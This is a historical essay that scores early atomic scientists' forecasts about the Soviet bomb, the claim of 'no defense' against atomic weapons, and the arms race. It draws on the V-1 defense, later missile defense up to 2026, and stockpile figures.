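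The two physicists were comparing several countries, some of which had not started work and might never do so. Their figure therefore makes more sense as the length of a project, starting whenever a government decides to build a bomb. Stalin decided in August 1945, so for the Soviet Union this reading gives 1950, which is also the date more favorable to the forecast. An ordinary reader in 1946 would probably have counted from the day he read the chapter. Franck's group avoided this ambiguity by counting from the first demonstration of the weapon.

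A forecast of "five years" with no start date can also slide forward. Gordin observes that people who said "five years" in 1945 kept saying it in 1947 and 1949, until it meant five years from whenever they were speaking. Laurence, who had flown with the Nagasaki mission, wrote in November 1948 that "We still have about four years, as of today", although a five-year count from Hiroshima had less than two years left. The CIA's 1948 estimate included dates that fit both versions, mid-1950, which was five years after the first explosions, and mid-1953, which was five years after the agency wrote it.

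New information can justify changing the date in a forecast. The CIA had learned that slow progress had seriously worried "the highest Soviet authority" in the summer of 1947. This was some evidence of delay, but it also meant that Stalin or someone close to him was pushing the project. In any case, the CIA told Truman that nothing it had received since December required a change in its argument.

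In May 1948, Compton told a reporter that the Soviet Union would need at least four more years to get the bomb and said, "I won't be surprised if they don't get it before 1970". The Denver conference had forecast a date between December 1948 and December 1950, so the absence of a Soviet bomb in May 1948 was no evidence against its forecast. Compton may never have agreed with that forecast. If he did, he had since added years to his own for no apparent reason.

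### What the forecasters assumed

Forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have the bomb depended on judgments about Soviet science, industry and uranium, how badly Stalin wanted the bomb, and how much his spies could help. The two camps disagreed least about the science. Many of the American physicists had met leading Soviet nuclear physicists between the wars and thought them as capable of solving the problem as the scientists at Los Alamos. Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet scientists, at least in public. But in September 1945 he estimated that they would need only three years to acquire the scientific knowledge, assuming efficient administration and help from Germans.

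The Soviets had German help, and American intelligence knew it. In 1946 Adolf Krebs, a German physicist, returned from a job interview in the Soviet Union and crossed into western Berlin. According to Steury, he reported that a German team near Moscow was "segregating uranium on a production scale". The CIA's analysts decided that a shortage of good ore canceled out any German contribution.

Groves thought the physicists were naive about industry, and he had consulted industrialists. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the company that built the Hanford plutonium works. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow, and Read remembered Soviet mechanics letting the machinery pound itself to pieces. He said the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things" even with the American blueprints. On June 1 four more industrialists spoke to the Interim Committee,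 which was advising the government on postwar atomic policy. Houghton describes all of them as dismissive of Soviet industry and says Groves grew more confident in his estimate as he listened.

Their numbers gave him less support than their tone did:

- Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, said that a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, assuming they had the basic plans.
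- George Bucher of Westinghouse said that with captured Germans they might have an electromagnetic pilot plant for separating uranium in nine months, and a fully working one in no less than three years.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide said at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium by forcing it as a gas through very fine barriers. He thought the barrier alone would take five.
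- James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet equipment could be made precise enough for a plant like his, but Houghton gives no figure from him.

A country needs only one of these plants to make a bomb. The Americans built several kinds at once because they did not know which would work, but after the Smyth Report another country could choose. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the relevant estimate was Carpenter's four or five years from June 1945, which meant between mid-1949 and mid-1950. He gave this as a minimum and assumed the Soviets had plans that they had only in part. Still, the estimate from Carpenter, who headed the company that built Hanford, was consistent with what happened, but Groves later told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years.

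In his 1948 article, Groves wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them the "complete blueprints" on the day Japan surrendered. The diffusion plant alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the drawings for all of Oak Ridge would have weighed more than 230 tons. Houghton calls this reasoning mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side will do the job exactly as one's own side did. The weight of the drawings reflects all the work the Americans did, including work on methods that a later builder could skip.

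Groves also believed that he had cornered the known uranium. The Allied purchases did slow the Soviet project, but he wrongly assumed that little other uranium existed. Franck's group was closer to the truth in thinking that large Soviet reserves were very likely. The CIA's analysts kept relying on prewar geological surveys even after evidence from Germany suggested they were wrong.

The evidence came from a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer there reported that the works was making distilled metallic calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The comparison exaggerates a little, because the Americans used magnesium instead of calcium to extract uranium metal from ore. Steury says that calcium that pure, in that quantity, could only have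 been used to extract uranium. The analysts calculated that it would be enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

The analysts compared this with their figure for Soviet uranium reserves and trusted the reserve figure. In their summary of June 1, 1947, they recognized that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but argued that the Soviets lacked the ore for them and probably had no more than a very small pilot reactor. They assumed that from there the Soviets would match the American pace of 1942 to 1945, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a bomb. A year later they raised their estimate of Soviet ore, but the CIA used the change to predict more bombs and kept 1953 as the most probable date for the first one. After the test, Willard Machle, the agency's head of scientific intelligence, complained of "the almost total failure of conventional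 intelligence" and blamed estimates that rested entirely on geology.

Much of the gap between Groves and the physicists came from different assumptions about Soviet political will. Groves told the House that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it "threw security to the winds". His September figures, three years for the scientific work and five years of "major effort" on the industrial problems, are consistent with this. They give a date of 1950 if the two ran at the same time and 1953 if the science had to come first. His five-year minimum suggests that he thought they could overlap. Assuming a maximum effort, then, his forecast was about a year out and slightly better than Szilard's. But he doubted that the Soviet Union could make such an effort. Franck's group had assumed that it would, and that the race would begin in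 earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration.

Groves's estimate for the Senate applied to a country working in complete secrecy, which he thought would slow the work down. Szilard, who agreed with Groves about very little, also thought secrecy had slowed the American project. Leviero reported that Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the Army had delayed the bomb by eighteen months by keeping scientists in separate compartments. The Soviet project was about as secret as such a project can be. By March 1948, according to CIA field reports, no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. Groves's condition was therefore met, or very nearly, but his forecast was still wrong by more than a decade.

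Hardly any forecasters took Soviet espionage into account. The physicists who gave low figures did not know about it. Groves knew more about it than the others, but Gordin thinks he left it out of his forecast altogether. As late as July 1950, five months after the arrest of Fuchs, the CIA's official view was that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

### Why the better informed gave later dates

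Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to estimate later dates, and that less informed people were generally closer to the truth.

He attributes the later dates to what people with access to secret information knew. Groves had seen how much industry a bomb required, and he knew about the uranium purchases, which were among the most closely guarded secrets. Both were good reasons to expect a long delay. Secrecy also kept American agencies from freely combining what they knew, so each could find facts to suit itself. The Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, perhaps afraid of becoming obsolete, expected it later. None of the agencies had agents in the Soviet Union who could have corrected them.

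Gordin attributes the accuracy of the lower guesses to Stalin. Groves was right that poor industry and scarce uranium were the main obstacles, since Soviet physicists had been working on the theory since the middle of the war. But he estimated what the Soviet economy could do under normal conditions, and Stalin could use coercion to shorten the industrial delays. Gordin thinks the physicists' estimate was closest because physics was the one part of the work that coercion could not speed up.

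The second explanation is more convincing than the first finding. Access is hard to separate from timing, since most of the good scientific forecasts date from 1945 and 1946, while Compton and Oppenheimer made their bad ones in 1948, when nearly everyone's forecasts were too late. Laurence had much less access than Compton, but in 1948 both forecast 1952. Bethe was not an outsider, since he had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Gordin also places the CIA outside the inner circles of the Manhattan Project, but Steury says that many of its atomic analysts were physicists and engineers who came from the project's foreign intelligence section.

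A narrower version of the finding holds up. Groves knew in detail how hard it had been for Americans to build the bomb, but he knew almost nothing about how a determined dictatorship would do it. The CIA had the same problem. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) found that in many cases the agency's estimates rested solely on American and German experience. Langmuir, by contrast, had been to the Soviet Union and came back impressed by its scientists. Time reported that he also told the Senate that secrecy would not save the United States.

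### What counted as having the bomb

A Soviet bomb could mean a working reactor, a test explosion, a stockpile, or a weapon that could reach Chicago, and these might come years apart. Few forecasters said which they meant. Gordin calls this the problem of specification, and he thinks it helps explain why the "five years" forecast lasted so long. A forecaster could honestly repeat the figure because he was no longer predicting quite the same thing. The agreement among so many clever people was also reassuring, although their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

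The more careful forecasts show how much the date depends on what counts as having the bomb. The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start of 1945, and eight or ten to draw even. In 1946 the CIA expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953 but a stockpile only by 1956. A study from the late 1940s by the Air Materiel Command, part of the American air forces, judged it unlikely that Russia would have atomic weapons "in quantity" for eight to fifteen years, and concluded that Russia would not start a war in that time. The estimate may have been right for whatever number "in quantity" meant, but the first Soviet test would still have surprised anyone who took it to mean a single bomb.

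The table treats every forecast as a prediction of the first Soviet test, because that test ended the American monopoly. This is a little unfair to anyone who meant a usable arsenal. Reading Groves's forecast that way would help him only slightly, since he spoke of the time needed "to do this work", and his own project had produced only its first few bombs.

### Whether the physicists were vindicated

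Judged by the same standards as the other forecasts, Franck's group, Langmuir and the Denver conference were right. Szilard was partly right, since the Soviet Union got the bomb but clearly not on his date. Seitz and Bethe were right if their "about five years" is counted from Hiroshima, and partly right if it is counted from their book. Planners who relied on any of these estimates would have correctly expected a short monopoly, which was what mattered for policy, while those who relied on an estimate of 15 to 20 years would have been badly misled.

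The dates don't suggest that the scientists shaded their estimates as the Air Force and the Navy did, although short dates were useful to their campaign because they made international control seem urgent. The shortest date with the scientists' names on it is in Franck's secret memorandum, which they wrote before the public knew about the bomb. Szilard signed it, and he gave a longer figure when he testified in public four months later.

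The physicists' dates were better than their reasons for them. They relied mainly on the quality of Soviet science, which was not what delayed the project. They gave less weight to delays in industry, which Stalin then made shorter than anyone could reasonably have expected. Spying, which none of them had allowed for, probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two as well. Without it, Seitz and Bethe would look best, Szilard would be nearly right, and Langmuir and Franck's group would be a year or more too early.

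The scientists had made this kind of forecast before, about Germany, and got it wrong. In 1942 American scientists began to fear that the Germans would have a bomb first, and many believed that the German project was well ahead. In 1944 American intelligence found that it was far behind, as Houghton recounts. The physicists' great respect for their foreign colleagues misled them about Germany but helped their forecasts about the Soviet Union. Two forecasts are too few to show whether they were good judges of foreign bomb projects or simply inclined to expect a bomb soon. After Hiroshima, though, every government knew that a bomb would work, which gave the scientists one sound reason to treat the Soviet case differently.

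Compton and Oppenheimer are the strongest evidence against the idea that expertise produced the good forecasts. They had directed the laboratories at Chicago and Los Alamos, and few people alive knew more about making a bomb. In a letter of April 14, 1948, Oppenheimer wrote that, with all due caution, he tended to believe the Soviet Union would not have atomic weapons "for a long time to come". He thought the same even of radiological warfare, which is much simpler because it spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The Soviet crash program was then in its third year, and it tested its first bomb sixteen months later. Oppenheimer later called his forecast "a bad guess".

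## The claim that there was no defense

Once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, Americans had a practical reason to ask whether atomic bombs could be stopped. The Emergency Committee had already answered in the second of the six statements that Princeton Alumni Weekly printed: "There is no military defense against atomic bombs and none is to be expected." The first half describes the situation in 1946, while the rest is a forecast with no end date, so even a working defense built next year would count against it.

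Whether the forecast has held depends on what "defense" means. People have used the word for at least four things:

- Complete protection: stopping every bomb before it reaches a city.
- Damage reduction: stopping some of the bombs, or sheltering and scattering people so that the rest kill fewer of them.
- Protection of the retaliatory force: keeping enough bombers or missiles intact to strike back.
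- Deterrence, which stops no bombs at all if the threat of retaliation fails.

### What the scientists meant

Louis Ridenour, a physicist and radar expert, wrote the chapter "There is no defense" in *One World or None*, the collection by Morrison, Shapley and colleagues (1946). According to Time's *World War III Preview*, he explained why even the most elaborate precautions would let a good proportion of the bombs through, and he thought a few would be enough. His claim was about complete protection, so shooting down half of an attacking force would not have refuted it.

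The Committee's second statement makes the most sense when read the same way. The Committee dealt with damage reduction separately, in its fourth statement, on the futility of preparedness. None of the six statements mentions protecting a retaliatory force. But a reader could easily have taken a phrase as short as "no defense" to cover every kind of defense.

Complete protection would also have to stop bombs that didn't come by air, such as one in a ship's hold, and interceptors can't do that. Edward Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, warned in the same book that saboteurs could keep the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT under the counter of a candy store. He thought that guarding against this would require a tighter police state than any in history. Franck and colleagues had also feared that an enemy would plant bombs in American cities in advance. Brodie (1946), in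 *Implications for Military Policy*, doubted that this would appeal to an aggressor except in ports open to foreign ships. No state is known to have tried it.

Most of the senior officers who spoke publicly about the question in 1945 were more hopeful than the scientists about finding a defense against atomic bombs. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October that there had never yet been a weapon man could not counter, and President Truman told Congress much the same later that month. The House Naval Affairs Committee circulated a statement that electronic devices could already explode atomic bombs far short of their targets. Scientists denied this at once, and the people who had made the claim disowned it.

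### The best day against the V-1

Some of the best evidence available in 1946 came from London. Germany began attacking the city in June 1944 with V-1s, pilotless jet aircraft that carried ordinary explosive. The British defended it with fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons.

The defenders' record day was August 28. Duncan Sandys, who chaired the Cabinet committee on countermeasures, told reporters that the Germans had launched 101 V-1s, of which the defenders brought down 97 and four reached London, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Defeat of Flying Bomb*. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the defenses, wrote in his official despatch, printed in The London Gazette (1948), that 97 bombs approached, the defenders brought down 90, and four reached London. One of the accounts may have confused the number that approached with the number brought down. By either count,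 about 96 percent of the bombs did not reach London.

Four V-1s did limited damage to a city that size, but four atomic bombs would have been a catastrophe. Time reported the book's estimate that a single atomic bomb over Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people. Alexander's *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'* puts the death toll of the whole V-1 campaign in Britain at 6,184, so the estimated toll from one atomic bomb was nearly fifty times as high.

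Suppose the defenders have a 96 percent chance of stopping each bomb, whatever happens to the others. Their chance of stopping two bombs is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent. Their chance of stopping all of 100 bombs is 0.96 to the power 100, or about 1.7 percent. An attacker needs only 17 bombs for an even chance of getting at least one through.

| Share of bombs stopped | Average number that get through, out of 100 | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Chance of stopping all of 100 | Chance of stopping all of 1,000 |
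|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (whole V-1 campaign) | 47 | 0.2% | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| 96% (August 28, 1944) | 4 | 66% | 1.7% | Practically nil |
| 99% | 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The calculation assumes that the defenders' failures are independent, but they probably would not be. A broken radar would affect the defense against every bomb in its area. In an extreme case, a defense might stop every bomb on 96 days out of 100 and none on the other four. It would also stop 96 percent of the bombs on average, and it would have a 96 percent chance of complete protection on any given day, but on a bad day it would lose every city. When failures occur together, complete protection is more likely than in the table, but the losses on bad days are much worse.

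The table also assumes that every bomb works. Sandys said that about 2,000 of the 8,000 V-1s were lost in France, over the Channel or in open country far from their target. If a quarter of 100 atomic bombs were also lost, the defenders would face 75, and their chance of stopping them all would rise to about 5 percent.

The most important assumption is that the defenders get a shot at every bomb. Suppose the attacker adds 900 decoys that look exactly like the 100 real bombs, and the defenders have 200 interceptors. They can shoot at only a fifth of the objects, so they engage about 20 real bombs, stop about 19, and let about 81 through, even though each interceptor works as well as before. Extra real bombs would also use up interceptors, and those that got through would add to the damage.

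Defenders can use the same arithmetic by adding a second layer. If two layers each stop 96 percent of the bombs and fail independently, only 0.16 percent get through, which raises the chance of stopping all 100 to 85 percent. But a decoy that fools both layers removes most of this benefit, so much depends on whether the layers fail independently.

The 96 percent figure was exceptional. On the night of June 15, 1944, the Germans launched 244 V-1s, the defenders brought down 33, and 70 landed on London. The guns were then destroying less than a tenth of the bombs they fired at. In mid-July Hill moved the guns and 23,000 men and women to the coast, where the gunners could make better use of new American radar and of shells that exploded when they came near a target. According to Alexander, the guns' success rate in the following weeks was 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and 74 percent. Over the whole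 campaign the defenders destroyed 3,957 of the 7,488 bombs they observed, or 53 percent. They failed for many weeks before they became effective, and an atomic attack would not have given them that time.

The V-1 was in some ways an easy target, since it flew straight and could not dodge, and Allied bombing had wrecked the German transmitters that might have jammed British radar. But Hill explained that it flew too high for the light guns and too low and fast for the heavy ones, and Sandys thought it eight times as hard to bring down as a bomber on a straight course. Only aircraft could carry an atomic bomb in 1946, so this comparison might have encouraged the defenders. However, Caldwell reported in *U.S. Must Build Civil Defense* that the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, expected to shoot down at best 30 of every 100 planes attacking the United States. At that rate, the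 chance of shooting down every plane in a group of ten is about six in a million.

The Germans' V-2 rocket was harder to defend against. Brodie wrote that long-range rockets baffled the defense but had been extremely expensive for weapons that were inaccurate and could strike only once. He thought an atomic warhead would make them well worth the money.

### Missile defense since 1968

By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles that could carry hydrogen bombs between continents in about half an hour. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a limited missile defense intended mainly against China. Its Spartan missiles would use nuclear explosions to attack warheads above the atmosphere, and its Sprint missiles would do the same to any that got through.

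In March 1968, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin argued against missile defense systems in *Scientific American*. Bethe had written the "no essential secret" chapter with Frederick Seitz in 1946, and Garwin was a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. They thought an attacker could defeat the defense more cheaply than the defender could improve it. In space, there is no air to slow a decoy balloon, so it travels with the warhead and radar has trouble telling them apart. The atmosphere slows the balloon much more than the warhead, but once they separate, the defender has very little time and can protect only a small area around each interceptor base. Nuclear explosions high up, including the defender's own, can temporarily blind the radars. If these methods fail, the attacker can still send more warheads than there are interceptors.

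Advocates answered that an imperfect defense could still be worth having. Donald Brennan, a strategist who made the case in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969, thought a government should care more about saving its own people than about killing the enemy's. An attacker also has to design decoys without being able to test them against the defender's radars, and he gives up some of his payload to carry them. A new nuclear power might not have good decoys, and a missile launched by accident would probably come alone. These are serious points about reducing damage, but they don't contradict Ridenour's claim. Garwin and Bethe claimed more than he had, because they thought even China could get around the proposed system.

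In 1969 the Nixon administration renamed the plan Safeguard and redesigned it mainly to protect American missiles. The bitter fight over it ended in a professional inquiry into the scientists' testimony. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviets kept theirs around Moscow, while the Americans closed theirs in North Dakota within months of finishing it.

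The treaty makes the Committee's forecast harder to judge. From 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, it barred both countries from building a nationwide defense, so the lack of one doesn't prove that nobody could have built it. But they accepted the ban partly because each expected the other to overwhelm any defense with more missiles, which was much of Garwin and Bethe's argument.

President Reagan came closer than anyone before him to promising complete protection when he called on scientists in March 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative investigated lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that finding out whether the beam weapons could work would take a decade or more of research. Bethe opposed the program, and Seitz, his co-author in 1946, defended it.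 The program ended in 1993 without deploying a defense.

The system that followed was much more modest. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea by colliding with their warheads in space. In tests between 1999 and 2023, the interceptors hit the target in 12 of about 20 attempts. At that rate, firing four at each warhead would stop it about 97 percent of the time if the failures were independent, which is close to the British record of August 1944. But 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 75 percent. These figures are probably too favorable, because the testers controlled the conditions.

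The American Physical Society returned to the question in 2025, in a study limited to missiles of the kind North Korea might launch. Its panel expected many of the hard problems to remain unsolved for at least 15 years. One way around decoys is to destroy a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release any. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, and interceptors in orbit don't stay near the launch site. The panel estimated that about 16,000 of them would be needed to counter ten missiles launched together. The society had been skeptical before, so it is not a neutral judge, but the difficulty with orbits is a matter of physics.

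President Trump nevertheless ordered a far more ambitious system in January 2025, which he later called Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion, be ready before his term ends in January 2029, and stop very close to 100 percent of missiles. The plan directly challenges the Committee's forecast, but as of late 2026 the deadline is more than two years away, so the program is not yet evidence for either side. Even a system that worked as promised might not be enough. If it had a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, an average of ten would get through in an attack with 1,000, and Russia keeps more than that deployed.

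Recent interceptions of conventional missiles are better evidence that defenses have improved, and they show that "no defense" was wrong if it meant that nobody could hit a missile. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 percent of them. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. Israeli officials put the interception rate at about 86 percent, and the missiles that got through killed around thirty people.

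But these results do not settle whether a defense against nuclear missiles would work. Iranian missiles have a much shorter range than intercontinental ones and come down more slowly. Israel is a small country, and its defenders could ignore missiles heading for open ground. Above all, they could miss some missiles and still succeed. A defense with an 86 percent chance of stopping each nuclear warhead would have only a 22 percent chance of stopping all of ten.

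Read as a forecast about complete protection, "no defense" has been right for eighty years. The Federation of American Scientists, which was likely to agree with the claim, called it "still true" in 2007. No country has since acquired a defense that could protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. The Committee set no end date for the forecast, so it could still prove wrong.

### Reducing the damage

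Caldwell ran the American government's civil defense program, and he used Vandenberg's figure to argue for more preparation. If seven planes in ten would get through, people needed to know what to do in an attack. Ridenour could have used the same figure to argue that there was no defense. The two arguments are compatible, because stopping 30 planes out of 100 would save some cities while others would still be bombed.

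Franck's group had worked out in 1945 what it would take to protect the country by dispersal. They assumed that an enemy with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. They thought an attack would not be worth making if the United States could lose any 500 square miles of targets without being crippled. Their figure for the country's area, about six million square miles, was far too high, but the true area would still have left plenty of room to disperse.

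Their calculation depended on the bombs being fairly weak. They expected a 20,000-ton bomb to destroy about three square miles. The area destroyed by blast grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the explosive force, so a ten-megaton bomb, 500 times as powerful, would destroy about 190 square miles. Three such bombs would be enough to destroy the whole 500 square miles. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb of about that size in November 1952, and after that dispersal looked much less promising. The Committee had at least been right that the bombs would become more destructive.

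Brodie was also doubtful about shelters. He reported that some scientists thought it practically impossible to ventilate deep shelters while keeping out radioactive gases. He concluded that the only way to save city dwellers was to evacuate them in a crisis, though evacuation also had enormous problems.

Some bomb scientists did not accept that preparation was futile. Eugene Wigner, who had written a chapter of *One World or None*, became a prominent advocate of civil defense in the 1960s. Edward Teller argued in *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962) that a third world war would be far worse than anything in memory but would not destroy mankind. He thought it would destroy the United States as a nation if the country did not prepare. Teller had worked on the wartime bomb and pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb, so he was no more detached than the Committee, but he knew the effects of the weapons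 as well as its members did.

The claim that there was "no defense" is wrong if it means that nothing can reduce the damage, since shooting down a bomber or building a shelter out of range of the blast can save lives. The Committee's word "futile" is harder to judge. Preparation might save a large share of the people threatened by a few bombs and make little difference against thousands, but nobody has tested it in either case. The Committee also said that attempting preparedness would ruin American society. The United States never attempted it on the scale the Committee meant, so that forecast was never tested. Switzerland built enough shelter places for its whole population without any obvious harm to its social order, which is some evidence against the forecast, but only about shelters and only for a small, rich country.

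### Protecting the power to strike back

Brodie thought the first task of American security policy was to make sure the country could retaliate after an attack. Reducing vulnerability might largely mean preserving the forces that would strike back, not all of which had to survive. He wrote that the threat of retaliation "does not have to be 100 per cent certain", and that it was enough for there to be a good chance of it, or even for the attacker to believe there was a good chance.

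This makes an imperfect defense much more useful for protecting missiles than for protecting cities, where nearly every interception must succeed. Suppose an enemy sends 100 warheads, one at each of 100 American missiles, and a defense stops only 30 of them. At least 30 missiles survive, enough to destroy 30 cities. If the same warheads were aimed at 100 cities, the same defense would leave 70 destroyed.

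The United States protected its retaliatory force mostly without interceptors, by putting missiles in concrete silos and, from 1960, in submarines that an enemy could not reliably find. Franck's group had expected retaliation to be "greatly handicapped", because the United States would have to deliver its bombs by air to an enemy spread over a large territory. That was reasonable in 1945, but long-range missiles made it out of date within about fifteen years. The claim of "no defense" is wrong if applied to protecting retaliatory forces, though there is no sign that Ridenour or the Committee meant it that way.

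Oppenheimer had called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors", and Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not need to fear retaliation. Nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki. That counts against anyone who thought deterrence could not protect a city for long, but it doesn't prove that deterrence was the reason. We therefore can't score "no defense" as a claim about deterrence from the absence of nuclear attacks alone. The Committee could also fairly have said that deterrence was not a military defense, because it works by leaving both sides' cities exposed. The 1972 treaty deliberately kept them exposed.

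## Forecasts of the arms race itself

A country needs only a few dozen surviving bombs to threaten terrible retaliation, but by 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 between them. The atomic scientists had expected an arms race from the start. Their forecasts about the weapons were mostly right, and their errors were usually underestimates. They were much worse at forecasting how governments and citizens would respond.

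### The start of the race and the date of parity

The Franck Report predicted that, without an effective international agreement, the arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb. This was right, as no agreement came and Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945. For about two years, though, only the Soviet Union was hurrying. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, according to its government's declassified count.

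Franck's group thought that if the Americans kept working hard, other nations might need eight or ten years to catch up, which would put parity between 1953 and 1955. In the table, the American figures up to 1986 come from the US government's count, and the Soviet ones are outside estimates. The 2026 figures, which leave out retired warheads, are estimates from the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) and Kristensen and Korda's *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026).

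| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1978 | 24,400 | 25,400 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The parity forecast was badly wrong if parity means an equal number of bombs. The United States had about twelve times as many as the Soviet Union in 1955, and the Soviet Union caught up only around 1978, 33 years after Hiroshima.

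The forecast was close if judged by weapon design. In November 1952 the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy hydrogen. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb nine months later. In November 1955, ten years and three months after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union dropped a full hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. The United States first did so in May 1956. Franck's group didn't say whether drawing even meant in numbers or in quality, so it seems fair to call the forecast partly right.

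Franck's group also expected the United States to have "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years. It had 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, which surely fits that description. But the group thought bombs would stay scarce as long as they had to be made from uranium or thorium. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,100, all made from uranium or from plutonium produced from uranium in reactors. The group was right to doubt that anyone could monopolize the ore, but it underestimated how many bombs the ore would yield. Urey made a better estimate soon after the war, when he thought it reasonable to assume that a country making enough effort could produce 10,000 bombs. The United States passed that number in 1959.

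### Cheap, numerous and more destructive

In its first statement, the Emergency Committee said that bombs would be cheap and numerous and would become more destructive. It was right that they would be numerous. The world total peaked in 1986 at between 64,000 and 70,000 warheads, depending on the estimate. At the start of 2026, nine countries had about 12,187, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

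The claim that bombs would be cheap was harder to believe in 1945, because the Manhattan Project had spent $2 billion and the Army Air Forces had dropped two bombs on Japan. In *Atomic Weapons* (1946), the text of a talk he gave in November 1945, Oppenheimer said that a cost estimate based on those numbers would be about a thousand times too high for any country that armed seriously. That works out to about $1 million a bomb, the bottom of Urey's range.

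American spending since then bears him out. A Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz found that between 1940 and 1996 the United States spent about $409 billion, in 1996 dollars, on developing and building its bombs. It made about 70,000, at an average of about $6 million each. Oppenheimer's $1 million would have been nearly $9 million in 1996 dollars.

The same study put the total cost of American nuclear forces at about $5.5 trillion, so the bombs accounted for only about 7 percent. Most of the money went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them. It was therefore right to call the bomb "cheap", but misleading as a guide to the cost of an arsenal. Oppenheimer also said that atomic arms would "not break the economic back of any people that want it". Pakistan and North Korea have both built bombs despite being poor. North Korea tested its first in 2006, less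 than a decade after a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of its people.

Franck's group correctly forecast that within ten years a bomb weighing less than a ton could destroy over ten square miles of a city. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about five tons. By the mid-1950s the United States had the Mark 7 bomb, which weighed about 1,700 pounds and could explode with the force of about 60,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had burned out about 4.4 square miles with a quarter of that force. The area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power of the force, so the Mark 7 could have destroyed about 11 square miles.

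The forecast of ten square miles would have been slightly early by the group's own scale, on which the Mark 7 would have destroyed only about six. By Oppenheimer's scale, it was hardly a forecast, because he said the Nagasaki bomb would already have taken out ten square miles or a bit more "if there had been ten square miles to take out". By either scale, it was a modest expectation for a decade that also produced the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer did hint at a more powerful bomb in *One World or None*. *Time* quoted him on a type, already "investigated in a preliminary way", that would be too powerful for anything except targets the size of greater New York.

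### The hydrogen bomb on the radio

On February 26, 1950, less than a month after President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, the scientists Hans Bethe, Harrison Brown, Frederick Seitz and Leo Szilard discussed it on a national radio program, the University of Chicago Round Table. Brown, a chemist, asked most of the questions. The transcript appears in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950).

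Bethe said nobody could predict whether the bomb would work, but that the government's experts must think it probable and listeners should expect it to take several years. If it worked, he said, a bomb used in war would be at least 100 times as powerful as the existing atomic bomb, and he used a figure of 1,000 for the sake of argument. A bomb 1,000 times as powerful would destroy buildings ten times as far away and over 100 times the area, so a single one could destroy greater New York. Seitz added that the flash would severely burn people twenty miles away.

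These were good forecasts. The first full test came two years and eight months later and was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Bravo test of March 1954 reached 15 megatons (equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT), about 1,000 times Hiroshima. Its planners had expected only six megatons, according to a photograph caption in the 2025 reprint of Bethe (1950), *The Hydrogen Bomb*. Bethe's round number from four years earlier was therefore closer than the official forecast for that device, though partly by luck. He and Seitz were wrong about the early tests, which they thought would probably not be much bigger than ordinary atomic explosions.

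Bethe also thought that Truman's announcement more or less forced the Soviet Union to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government did order full development within weeks. But its physicists had been working on the idea since 1948 at the latest, so the announcement may have sped up the race without starting it.

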